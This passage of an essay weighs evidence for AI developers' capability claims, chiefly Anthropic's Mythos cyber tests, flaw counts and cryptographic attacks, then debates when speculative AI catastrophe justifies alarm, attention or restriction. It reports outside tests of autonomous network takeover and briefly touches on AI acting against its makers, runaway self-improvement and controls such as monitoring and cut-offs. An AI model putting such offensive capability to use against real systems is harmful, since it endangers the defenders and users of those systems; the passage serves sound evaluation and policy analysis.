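A count of the flaws a model has found can mislead if the developer leaves out the number of false alarms or a comparison with existing tools. If a program flags 10,000 lines of code and 1,000 of them contain real flaws, its owner can truthfully announce 1,000 discoveries, but somebody has to check all 10,000 lines to find them. And if an older, cheaper tool would have found 900 of them, the new program has added only 100. Marcus cited Khlaaf when he bet, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying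 new report on Mythos?*, that the model was "probably not as bad as they say".

In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, the security expert Bruce Schneier and David Lie complained that the public had seen only a "highlight reel". They wrote that human reviewers had checked 198 of the model's reports and agreed with its severity ratings 89 percent of the time, but that Anthropic hadn't said how often Mythos flagged sound code. They also reported that a security company, Aisle, had reproduced many of the published examples with smaller models that anyone can use. Finding a flaw is easier once someone has announced it, so this doesn't show that the smaller models would have found the flaws first. If they could have, Mythos would be less special and the danger would be more widespread.

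### The British test and the official response

The UK government's AI Security Institute got early access to the model and ran its own tests. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos succeeded at expert-level hacking tasks 73 percent of the time. No model could complete any of these tasks before April 2025.

These tasks test one skill at a time, so the institute also used a simulated company network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish, in three of ten attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that by mid-May a newer version of Mythos had finished the same network in six of ten attempts and a second network,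 which the April version had failed to finish, in three of ten.

The simulated networks had no defenders, and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms, so the institute wouldn't say whether Mythos could attack a well-defended system. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* reports that Ciaran Martin, the former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compared the test to a forward scoring against the world's worst goalkeeper.

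The institute's results are still the best early evidence about Mythos, because people outside Anthropic chose the tasks and counted the failures. But the institute tested whether the model could break into networks, not whether it had found thousands of flaws. The results also make Mythos look less unusual. In February, the institute had estimated that AI's hacking ability was doubling every 4.7 months, and The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that both Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 beat that trend.

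Officials and banks took the announcement seriously. Within about ten days the Bank of England said it had stepped up its testing of AI risks, and German banks said they were consulting the authorities. In June, agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, which includes the United States and Britain, warned about AI-driven attacks: "The timeline is not years, it is months." NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* notes that the agencies' statement named no AI company.

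These reactions are not separate confirmations, because banks and officials were partly responding to Anthropic's own announcement. Peter Swire, a cybersecurity professor at Georgia Tech, told Scientific American that security chiefs and vendors have good reason to stress the worst outcomes, and that many of his colleagues thought Mythos was "pretty much more of the same". Martin said that organisations rarely lose money by predicting disaster.

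### The public version

Withholding a product costs money, so it is a better signal than a warning alone. 80,000 Hours' *How scary is Claude Mythos?* (2026) argued that Anthropic was losing billions in revenue by not selling the model.

On 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic put a version of Mythos on sale. *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (Axios, 2026) reports that this version, Fable 5, used the same underlying model as Mythos and cost twice as much to use as the company's Opus models. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) notes that the release came just over a week after Anthropic had confidentially filed for its share offering. Eighteen days before the release, Anthropic had written that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough for such models.

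The public didn't get the ability the warning was about, so the release is weaker evidence against the warning than it looks. When someone asks Fable 5 for help with hacking or certain kinds of biology, the system passes the request to a weaker model. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes the public version as blocked from cybersecurity tasks. Anthropic had also said in April that it meant to release models of this class once it had suitable safeguards. Its head of product management, Dianne Penn, told Nolan that the company now felt more confident in its safeguards.

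The release is weak evidence about whether the danger was real, because a company that had invented the danger and a company that had found a workable filter would both have released the model. It does make the original decision to withhold the model less persuasive as evidence, since nine weeks of lost sales cost much less than giving up the product. After the release, customers could judge the model's general ability for themselves, but outsiders had to trust that a filter Anthropic had designed, and whose testing it had arranged, would keep the public safe.

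OpenAI later did something similar. Before releasing Astra in September, it said it would at first limit the model's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

### What happened to the thousands of flaws

Anthropic answered part of Khlaaf's objection on 22 May. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that Mythos had flagged 23,019 possible flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects (software whose code anyone may read) and had rated 6,202 of them as serious. Reviewers, mostly from six outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of those rated serious. They confirmed that 1,587 (90.6 percent) were real and that 1,094 (62.4 percent) were also serious.

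If the rest are like the ones the reviewers checked, Mythos had found nearly 3,900 serious flaws in open-source code alone, so "thousands" was a fair description. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, saw no clear public precedent for discoveries on this scale. Partners also reported large numbers, including Mozilla, which fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6.

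Finding flaws was much easier than repairing them. Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to the software's maintainers, who had fixed 75. Some asked the company to slow down. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found "something fishy" in figures showing so many flaws and so few repairs, and complained that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it. Anthropic said few flaws had been fixed because maintainers were overloaded and most of the usual 90 days for a repair still remained.

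That explanation became less convincing over time. Nearly five months after the launch, Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, went through Anthropic's public ledger. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 26,153 findings, of which 2,736 had reached the ledger. Maintainers had fixed 202 of those, and Anthropic had withdrawn 245. Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 fixes, which Garrity could not reconcile with the 202.

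Garrity took the withdrawals as a reason to doubt Anthropic's latest claim that 91.4 percent of its findings were real. But the 245 withdrawals were about 9 percent of the ledger's 2,736 cases, roughly what that claim implies. They were also more than half of the 449 cases (including two duplicates) that had reached an outcome. The true rate is probably closer to Anthropic's figure, because withdrawing a mistaken report takes less work than repairing a real flaw, but most of the ledger's cases were still open.

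Garrity's severity figures are more damaging. Of the findings that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5 percent as serious, while the maintainers rated 51.3 percent as serious. Anthropic's reviewers had already found a similar gap in May.

Mythos's results on curl, a data-transfer program that runs on an enormous number of devices, were even less flattering. Curl's maintainers received five reports from Mythos. According to Garrity, three were false alarms, one was a bug with no effect on security, and one was a real vulnerability. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, saw no evidence that Mythos found more advanced problems than earlier tools had, according to AI Productivity. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* reports that volunteers then found 18 more flaws, none of them severe. One was 25 years old, and Mythos had apparently missed it.

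Five reports on one unusually well-tested program can't overturn 1,752 reviews across many projects. Stenberg also doesn't dismiss AI in general. He writes in *curl up 2026 summary* (daniel.haxx.se, 2026) that the security reports reaching curl had gone from "AI slop" to "high quality chaos" by about March. That was before Anthropic announced Mythos, so other tools were improving as well.

### The HAWK result

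On 28 July Anthropic published a result that people could check without using the model. It concerned HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, which let a computer confirm who sent a message. Its designers meant it to resist quantum computers, which could one day break many of today's methods. The US standards agency, NIST, was considering it as a standard, and it had survived two years of expert review.

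Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview found a faster way to attack HAWK in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. The researcher working with it was not an expert in this kind of cryptography. The attack reduced the expected work of recovering a secret key for the smallest version of HAWK from 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to attack, and nobody was using HAWK yet.

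Anthropic published a paper and demonstration code. In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (Cryptography Engineering, 2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green explains that anyone could run the code against a weakened version of HAWK and see within hours that it worked. The designers accepted the result and withdrew HAWK. Doubling the size of its keys would have restored its strength but made it too inefficient to compete.

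Readers can't tell from the code how hard the discovery was. According to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), HAWK's co-designer Leo Ducas said that three or four earlier attacks had come very close. Daan van Gent, who had worked on one of them, thought only one modest step had been missing. A human researcher reached similar results later the same week. Mythos therefore performed at the level of good specialists on a problem they had nearly solved. That is remarkable for a machine but well short of superintelligence. Readers also have to rely on Anthropic's account for the 60 hours and for how little the researcher contributed.

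In a second result from the same announcement, Mythos improved the best known attack on a weakened form of AES, the cipher that protects much of the world's data. The attack was still far too slow for anyone to carry out, so nobody could confirm it by running it. Mythos found the attack in about a week, but two Anthropic researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct.

### When silence is evidence

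Economists have a rule for interpreting missing evidence, sometimes called the disclosure principle. If a speaker could easily publish favourable evidence but doesn't, listeners may infer that the evidence is weaker than they would otherwise have assumed.

Suppose every developer knows its model's false-alarm rate, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 percent. It can publish the rate for free but can't lie about it. If the public guesses 50 percent for any developer that stays silent, every developer with a lower rate does better by publishing. The silent developers then have rates between 50 and 100 percent, so the public should guess 75, and every developer below 75 does better by publishing too. This continues until only the developer with the highest rate has nothing to gain by publishing.

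The rule fails if publishing is dangerous. Suppose a quarter of developers have to stay silent for safety reasons, whatever their rate. The process then stops at 67 percent. Half of the silent developers are protecting the public and have an average rate of 50 percent, while the other half are hiding rates above 67 percent, which average about 83 percent. The public's best guess for a silent developer is therefore 67 percent, which is higher than its guess before it noticed the silence but far from 100 percent.

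Anthropic had good reason in April not to describe flaws that attackers could still use, but publishing the false-alarm rate would not have helped attackers. Listeners who followed the rule would have suspected that the rate was poor, but the rate Anthropic published six weeks later was fairly good. The rule assumes that the speaker already has the evidence, and in April reviewers had apparently checked only 198 reports. Anthropic could have avoided some suspicion by saying that it didn't know the rate yet.

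Anthropic's silence about existing tools is harder to excuse. Its May update compared Mythos with other AI models and quoted satisfied partners, but did not systematically compare it with the conventional tools Khlaaf had asked about. That comparison would have endangered nobody and cost little relative to the $100 million in usage credits Anthropic had promised its partners. It is reasonable to suspect that Mythos's advantage over those tools was smaller or less consistent than the launch suggested, and Stenberg's experience with curl supports that suspicion.

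A developer can also cite danger as an excuse for hiding something embarrassing. Anthropic partly addressed this problem in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a report on whether Mythos might act against its makers' wishes. The company cut some passages from the public version, but promised to show them to some outside reviewers and ask whether the cuts were appropriate. The public then has to trust the reviewers' judgement, which is easier than trusting the company's.

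### The cryptography statement of December 2026

On 2 December, three US government bodies announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use. The three bodies saw no immediate and widespread threat. On the same day, one of them, the National Security Agency, issued its own notice calling the discoveries "a significant threat", according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). *Confused by warnings?* (Kobie, 2026) reported that the government seemed to disagree with itself.

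Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that each had found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics, rather than in anyone's software, while testing unreleased models. They said the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's new quantum-resistant standards. They did not name any algorithm, and said they would not publish their methods or the exact dates of their discoveries.

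The exception for danger plainly applies here. A method for attacking encryption that people still depend on could help criminals, and other researchers would know where to look from the algorithm's name alone. Howard's observation about GPT-2 also applies, since the announcement itself has revealed that such weaknesses exist and that AI can find them. The companies' silence about the method is therefore very weak evidence that the discovery is unimpressive.

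The claim also has some outside support. On 3 December Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's NCSC, told journalists that "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid", and that it concerned algorithms in use. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency had learned of it from its US partner through classified channels. The NCSC has expert cryptographers and does not sell shares, so its confirmation is much stronger evidence than a second company's would be. But Whitehouse didn't say whether British experts had reproduced the result or had relied on the Americans, in which case the two governments provide only one confirmation between them.

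The companies also said they would move their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, a date that had previously been several years away. This takes money and staff time, and outsiders will be able to see some of it. It suggests both companies believe the weaknesses are real, though they were going to make the change eventually.

Reassuring claims need as much scrutiny as alarming ones. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* (Johnson, 2026) treats the joint statement as strong evidence that encryption was not about to collapse. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the companies and US officials as coordinating to calm fears after a week in which conflicting warnings had unsettled markets. Anthropic had sold its shares to the public only two weeks earlier. The claim that there was no immediate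 threat may well be true, but everyone who made it wanted people to stay calm.

The joint statement omits three steps that would offer better evidence without revealing a method. The companies could publish a digital fingerprint of their papers now, which would let readers confirm later that the papers existed in December and that nobody had altered them. They could let a few independent cryptographers read the work in secret and report on how serious it is. They could also set a date or a condition for publishing it, such as the end of the move to the new standards.

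Anthropic had published other cryptography work that same week, describing a theoretical quantum attack related to the new standards. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* that the NCSC judged that the work did not threaten the standards and told organisations to keep to their existing timetables. Any cryptographer who doubted the agency could read the public papers, but nobody outside a small circle can examine the withheld discovery.

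### Ranking the checks

The table ranks the available checks by how much trust in other people they require, from most to least. Neighbouring rows could sometimes swap, since a careful government agency may be more reliable than a careless outside test.

| Check | Example | What remains uncertain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Examples in a company's blog post | The launch of Mythos Preview | How often the model failed |
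| Totals that a company publishes | The Glasswing ledger | Whether the company counted correctly |
| Reports from users the company chose | Mozilla's 271 Firefox flaws | Whether other users would do as well |
| A government agency's word | The NCSC on the December discovery | What the agency checked itself |
| An outside test of the model | The AI Security Institute's simulated networks | Whether real defences would stop it |
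| Expert review of a published method | The attack on weakened AES | Whether the reviewers missed an error |
| Code that anyone can run | The attack on HAWK | How much people helped the model |
| A computer-checked proof | AI's recent mathematical proofs | Whether the theorem means what people think |

A computer-checked proof comes last because a program confirms that each step follows from the one before, so it doesn't matter who wrote the proof or why. People still have to read the theorem itself, and Green warns that everything depends on its wording, which often takes an expert to check. Checking the wording is easy for a famous problem, which mathematicians stated long ago, and harder for a new claim about a cipher.

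The stronger checks also tend to apply to narrower claims. Running the HAWK code proves that HAWK was weaker than its designers thought, but it doesn't show how well the same model would do in an attack on a bank. No proof or program could show that a model is too dangerous to release, because that depends on who would use it, what defences they would meet and how soon a rival will sell something similar. The most useful evidence on that question comes from tests of the model itself by people outside the company, which are in the middle of the table. A developer can allow such tests without releasing the model, as Anthropic did with the AI Security Institute.

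Checking is also slow, as it was for the AES attack, and Green thinks it is now the main obstacle to progress with AI-generated research. He writes that AI models are good at producing correct results but better at producing results that only look correct.

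## Whether possible future power justifies alarm now

Someone who finds a developer's claim credible still has to decide what to do about it. The Sun will almost certainly make the Earth uninhabitable in about a billion years, but nobody campaigns about it, because nothing people do this century would help. Alarm makes sense only if the chance of disaster is more than negligible and the harm would be great. Acting now must also achieve something that acting later would not, without requiring too great a sacrifice.

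### A rule for acting early

These conditions combine into a rule. Act now if:

> probability × loss × share of the loss averted by acting now > cost of acting

The value of acting now depends partly on the share of the loss that people can prevent by acting now but not by waiting. Suppose a disaster has a 5 percent chance of happening and would cause a loss of 1,000 units, and a safety programme would avert a tenth of that loss, but only if it began today. The programme is worth 0.05 × 1,000 × 0.1 = 5 units, so a government should pay for it if it costs 2 units but not if it costs 8.

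Two officials could both accept the 5 percent and the 1,000 units but disagree about the share. One expects AI to improve itself so quickly that later rules will come too late, and puts the share at 0.1. The other expects years of visible warning, during which a government could act with better information and do almost as well, and puts it at 0.01. The programme costs 2 units, and it is worth 5 units by the first official's estimate but only half a unit by the second's. Because they disagree about how much warning there will be, debating the probability of disaster would not reveal the source of their disagreement.

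The rule slightly overstates the cost of acting now. If the danger is real, people who wait and learn the truth in time will still bear that cost later. Acting now therefore costs them extra only in the 95 percent of cases where the danger isn't real, so the right-hand side should be 0.95 times the cost. The correction is tiny when the probability of danger is 5 percent, but at 50 percent it halves the right-hand side.

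### Whether anyone knows the probability

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think nobody can do this calculation for AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they point out that car insurers have records of past accidents and poker players know the exact rules. Forecasters of an AI catastrophe have no such records or rules, so their estimates are personal judgments that often differ by orders of magnitude.

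"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI does enormous harm that nobody intended, a "speculative risk", meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle the question. The paper compares it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the question. It doesn't count nuclear war as speculative, because more observation is unlikely to settle whether it will happen.

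The AI Futures Project, a group that expects very fast progress, rejects the distinction. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) notes that forecasters also disagree about nuclear war. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16 to 40 percent, and two groups of skilled forecasters once differed tenfold on the yearly risk of dying in one. Few people would conclude from such disagreement that governments should ignore nuclear war.

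The AI Futures Project's other example is COVID-19. In early March 2020, the economist Tyler Cowen described a split between people who extrapolated the growth in cases and people who thought very bad outcomes were unlikely because the world seldom changes that fast. The people who extrapolated were right. The group admits that other scares came to nothing, such as the panic over Halley's Comet in 1910, but it argues that being very unsure about a danger does not justify acting as if one were sure of safety.

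That seems right. The asteroid's 2 percent chance of hitting Earth was enough to justify more measurements, even though the true chance might have been zero. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably agree, since they want governments to make reducing uncertainty about AI a major aim of policy.

Deciding whether to act also requires less precision than forecasting. Dividing the cost by the product of the loss and the share gives the lowest probability at which acting is worthwhile. For the 2-unit programme, this is 2 ÷ (1,000 × 0.1), or 2 percent. Someone whose estimate ranges from 3 to 30 percent should fund the programme, because even the low end is above that threshold. AI progress has often surprised forecasters, so a range that wide may be the best anyone can honestly offer. The decision is harder when the range extends from well below the threshold to well above it.

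### Tiny chances of vast harm

If the loss is large enough, the rule can justify almost anything. If the loss were a trillion units instead of 1,000, the programme would still be worth 5 units when the chance of disaster was one in 20 billion. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a story in which a stranger asks for your wallet and promises a reward so large that handing it over seems worthwhile even if he is almost certainly lying.

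Warnings of extinction can lead to cost-benefit calculations that involve infinities, because some people count every life that might exist in the future as part of the loss. Narayanan and Kapoor remark that such calculations tend to produce absurd results.

At odds of one in 20 billion, though, nobody can tell whether an action makes catastrophe more or less likely. The safety programme might itself cause a catastrophe, perhaps by delaying an AI that would have stopped a pandemic. If that chance is also about one in 20 billion, the two cancel out and the calculation gives no reason to act either way. Anyone arguing for alarm therefore needs a probability they can give reasons for. There is no agreed minimum, but it shouldn't be very high, since homeowners sensibly insure against fires that have well under a 1 percent chance of happening in a given year.

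Most people raising the alarm about AI aren't relying on tiny probabilities. Amodei's range for the chance that humanity is destroyed starts at 10 percent. Someone who thought he was exaggerating tenfold would still put it at 1 percent, which makes the example programme worth 1 unit even without counting future generations. Critics can fairly say that these percentages are guesses, but that is a different objection from saying they are tiny.

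### How much harm a normal technology could do

Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so calling AI normal doesn't mean they consider it unimportant. They think AI will change society over decades, and that people can keep control of it without any technical breakthrough.

"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes inventing new AI methods from building products and from the slow adoption of those products by people and organisations. A laboratory can improve a model in months, but a company has to change how it works before it benefits. Electric motors had little visible effect on productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings around production lines. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it took up only 0.5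 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a program from the medical software company Epic that was meant to detect sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. It did well in the company's checks but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it partly relied on diagnoses doctors had already made.

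In another example, Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because AI would soon outperform them. By 2025 the Mayo Clinic, a leading American hospital, was using more than 250 AI models and had 55 percent more radiologists than in 2016, according to *Prospect*. Hinton has withdrawn the prediction.

Narayanan and Kapoor apply similar reasoning to catastrophe. They distinguish what a system can do from its power to change the world around it, and expect people to limit that power even as the system's abilities keep growing. In a famous thought experiment, an AI with the goal of making paperclips takes over the world's resources to make more of them. But a robot that stole paperclips when sent to the shop would fail long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. Companies can also limit a system's access, monitor what it does and install automatic cut-offs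 like those stock exchanges introduced after the "flash crash" of 2010.

The AI Futures Project replies that Narayanan and Kapoor focus on the most cautious institutions, although the boldest users determine the pace of adoption. Doctors, for example, didn't wait for hospitals to approve a system; in one survey, 76 percent said they used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. The users who matter most to the group's forecast are the AI companies, which already know how to use the technology and face few rules about using it in research.

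Historical patterns can also mislead people into expecting too little. Fisher and Severini recount how, in the early 2000s, the forecaster Theodore Modis fitted an S-shaped curve to the spread of the internet and predicted that use would level off at about 72 percent of people. In the United States, the figure has since passed 90 percent.

The two sides disagree about whether "superintelligence" means anything. Narayanan and Kapoor object that nobody can measure intelligence on a single scale. The AI Futures Project answers with a parody by Garfinkel and colleagues, which uses the same style of argument to conclude that no machine can be larger than a human. Size can also be measured in several ways, but a jumbo jet is larger than a person by any sensible measure. The parody is a fair reply to the objection, but it doesn't show that extra intelligence would bring as much power as the AI Futures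 Project expects.

Narayanan and Kapoor make a testable prediction that AI won't do much better than teams of trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they say interest in their essay surged after GPT-5 disappointed people, and call it "strange" that one product should change anyone's view of where AI is heading.

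Slow adoption does much less to limit deliberate misuse. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson asks whether AI is normal. He accepts the argument about jobs but not the one about safety. In their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor agree that an attacker can do harm without waiting for any organisation to adopt AI.

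Their optimism about hacking rests instead on defenders' advantage over attackers. For years, automated tools have been far better than unaided people at finding software flaws, and anyone could download them. Defenders got more out of these tools because they had better access to their own systems. But 15-year-olds brought down major shopping sites in the early days of the internet, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk again.

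Their view is therefore a good reason to expect AI to affect most jobs slowly, which fits the modest economic gains so far. It is a weaker reason to expect little harm from criminals using AI, or from what AI companies do with their best models before anyone else has them.

### What acting now achieves

People who prepare now for AI systems that nobody can yet describe may prepare for the wrong ones. Narayanan and Kapoor compare the present to the dawn of the Industrial Revolution, when it would have been useful to think about an industrial world but futile to try to predict electricity. They argue that people will be better placed to see what comes next once AI is much more advanced. On this view, waiting does little harm and helps people prepare for the right systems.

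The AI Futures Project responds by pointing to problems that earlier generations addressed too late. Building enough nuclear power stations to slow climate change would take decades, so construction should have started decades ago. Doctors prescribed antibiotics too freely, and some bacteria now resist almost all of them. To act in time in both cases, people needed to know only roughly what was coming and that the remedy would be slow.

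One way to decide which measures to start now is to sort them by how long they take and how much they depend on the details of the future technology. Replacing the encryption on millions of computers takes years, so it is worth starting before anyone has built a machine that could break it. Detailed rules for running a superintelligent AI depend almost entirely on what the AI is like, so most of that work can probably wait.

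Whether there will be time to respond later depends on how fast AI improves. In 2025, the AI Futures Project expected AI to begin improving itself in a loop within two to ten years, ending in systems far beyond ordinary human control. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take over its own research gradually. The AI Futures Project also expects a continuous process, but points out that continuous change can still be dangerously fast.

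The case for outright restrictions also depends on how much time they provide. Narayanan and Kapoor say that the public can get abilities close to those of the best models within months, so keeping a dangerous model from the public delays the danger only briefly. A few months can still be valuable if defenders use them to repair software, which was the reasoning behind Project Glasswing. If nobody uses the time, the restriction averts almost none of the loss.

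### What acting costs

Worry about superintelligence can use up time and political capital that other problems need. *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray* (O'Shaughnessy, 2023), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace article, gives the example of the voluntary promises that the White House had just negotiated with AI companies. The promises applied only to models "more powerful than the current industry frontier", so they covered little about the reliability of the products the companies were selling. Several of the companies had laid off the teams who worked on such problems.

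O'Shaughnessy had two further worries. Belief in imminent superintelligence might win support for measures with serious drawbacks, such as harsher limits on China's access to computer chips or licences that small companies couldn't afford. It might also turn AI into a matter of national security. Decisions would then move to bodies such as the G7, where civil rights groups and poorer countries have little say.

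Some of his reasons for doubting superintelligence now look weak. When companies were adding hundreds of millions of dollars to the cost of training, he thought the increases would be hard to sustain, but Meta's capital budget for 2026 alone is at least $135 billion. His warning about neglecting present problems still applies, though, because attention is limited whether or not superintelligence is coming.

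Narayanan and Kapoor argue more broadly against restriction. They want a higher standard of justification for measures that act on predicted harm, burden companies that haven't caused harm, or bypass normal lawmaking. Controlling nuclear weapons has taken treaties, inspectors, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, even with enriched uranium as a physical bottleneck. AI has no comparable bottleneck, so they expect controls on AI to grow harsher as the technology spreads.

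They also cite earlier restrictions that look misguided now. After the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, the first draft of a Senate bill would have made it a crime to share information about bomb-making on the internet. The US government also tried to limit encryption software because criminals might use it, but encryption later made online banking possible.

Restriction might even increase the danger. If only a few companies are allowed to build powerful models, many products will depend on the same ones, and a single flaw could affect them all. For anyone who finds this convincing, the share of the loss averted in the rule is negative, so a higher probability of disaster makes restriction look worse.

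A confident warning may also encourage a race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) presents a mathematical model of competition between two states, one ahead and one behind. In the model, the states race if they are sure that superintelligence is possible and don't much fear a catastrophe. Moderate uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible makes a pause rational in more situations, because there may be nothing to win. A warning that superintelligence is both near and deadly therefore gives rivals a reason to race and a reason to pause, and their response depends on which claim they believe.

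Most of these drawbacks come from restricting AI, and governments can do a lot without restricting it. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend "no regret" policies, which would help however AI turns out. They include whistleblower protection, mandatory accident reporting, early-warning systems and more technical expertise in government. These policies also address some of the present problems that O'Shaughnessy feared politicians would neglect.

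### Attention, preparation and restriction

People can pay attention to a possible danger, or prepare for it, without being alarmed, though they often argue as if the only alternative to alarm were to do nothing. Alarm is the sense that a danger is urgent enough to push other business aside. Attention means finding out more, for example by testing models and investigating accidents, and preparation means building defences that will help if the danger comes. Another possible response is restriction, which means stopping people from doing something they would otherwise do.

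The table applies the rule to each response, using a loss of 1,000 units and made-up figures for the rest.

| Response | Example | Cost in units | Share of the loss averted by acting now | Lowest probability that justifies it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attention | Outside tests of new models | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.1% |
| Preparation | Better defences for hospitals and power grids | 1 | 0.05 | 2% |
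| Restriction | A ban on training larger models | 50 | 0.2 | 25% |

On these figures, someone who puts the chance of disaster at 5 percent should support the tests and the defences but oppose the ban. Changing the figures can change the answer. If the ban would avert half the loss instead of a fifth, a 10 percent chance of disaster would be enough to justify it.

Public health specialists use similar reasoning about the weather. *From El Niño forecasts to proportionate public health action* (2026) recommends tolerating more false alarms for steps that need few resources, such as updating an alert to doctors, than for a large redeployment of staff. The smaller steps are often useful even if the forecast outbreak never comes, while the larger ones take people and money away from other diseases.

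The case for acting on weak evidence is even stronger for earthquakes. *The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy* (2019) argues that alerts are useful only to people for whom a missed earthquake is worse than a false alarm. These people should set their alert threshold well below the level of shaking that causes damage, because with a threshold at that level, the most common result would be a missed alert.

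A false earthquake alert takes a few minutes of a school's day while the children hide under their desks, but a country that bans a technology by mistake may lose years of medical research. The reasoning behind earthquake alerts therefore supports testing AI models and strengthening hospitals on thin evidence, but it doesn't support a ban when the evidence is equally thin.

### What people do after false alarms

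Even a warning with few obvious downsides may do harm if it makes people ignore the next one. Tornado warnings are useful for studying this effect because forecasters issue many of them and everyone soon finds out whether each was right.

Records of American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 suggest that the effect is real and large. Other things being equal, tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings had been false. Where that share was one standard deviation higher, roughly a typical difference between areas, expected deaths were 12 to 29 percent higher and expected injuries were 14 to 32 percent higher.

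In *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) used four surveys of people in the southeastern United States and reached a different conclusion. The true share of false alarms in a county didn't predict whether residents took protective action. Residents thought the warnings were more accurate than they were, and their impressions of how many were false didn't match the local record. People who perceived more false alarms were more likely to take shelter. The researchers concluded that fears of a complacent public "may be overblown".

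Neither kind of evidence is decisive. Deaths matter most, but places with many false alarms may differ in ways that the records don't capture, such as how well houses stand up to wind. Surveys depend on what people say about their own behaviour. False alarms probably do some harm, but the public seems to forgive many of them. *Cry Wolf Effect?* puts the average share of US tornado warnings that are false at 75 percent, and the 4,162 people who took the surveys still tended to overrate the warnings.

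Individual communities can lose patience with false alarms. In the town of Carnation, Washington, an emergency siren has repeatedly gone off by mistake. One resident told *Nautilus* in 2025 that she would now wait and try to find out whether an alarm was real, a delay that could kill her in a real emergency.

Failing to warn can be worse for trust than warning too often. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* (2026) compares reactions to several volcanoes. In 1976 the authorities evacuated the area around La Soufrière on Guadeloupe. The major eruption they feared never came, but people later judged the evacuation justified. Failures to warn before deadly eruptions at Nevado del Ruiz in Colombia in 1985 and at Whakaari in New Zealand in 2019 brought lasting criticism.

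It is hard to say how much of this applies to AI. People in Alabama know that tornadoes are real, and every few years one of the warnings comes true nearby. Nobody has seen an AI catastrophe, so warnings of one can't build up a record of successes. The weather service also has nothing to sell and is a single source of warnings, whereas a careful AI researcher may lose credibility because of something a chief executive said. Sheltering from a tornado takes minutes, and people will probably tolerate fewer false alarms when responding would mean giving up a useful product or a job.

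Many AI warnings never strictly become false alarms, because the speaker gave no date by which the harm would happen. People can still get tired of them. Seven years after OpenAI's caution about GPT-2, when Anthropic withheld Mythos, people still cited that caution as a standard example of exaggeration.

The volcano researchers' advice on wording is more useful for AI than the tornado statistics. They suggest presenting an alert as a sign of raised risk, because people lose trust fastest when they hear a prediction that then fails. Fire-danger ratings work this way, and nobody treats a "high" rating as a mistake if no fire starts that day. Someone who gives a 10 percent chance of an AI disaster will look wrong nine times out of ten even if the figure is right, so it's worth explaining this at the start.

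### The Hugging Face incident

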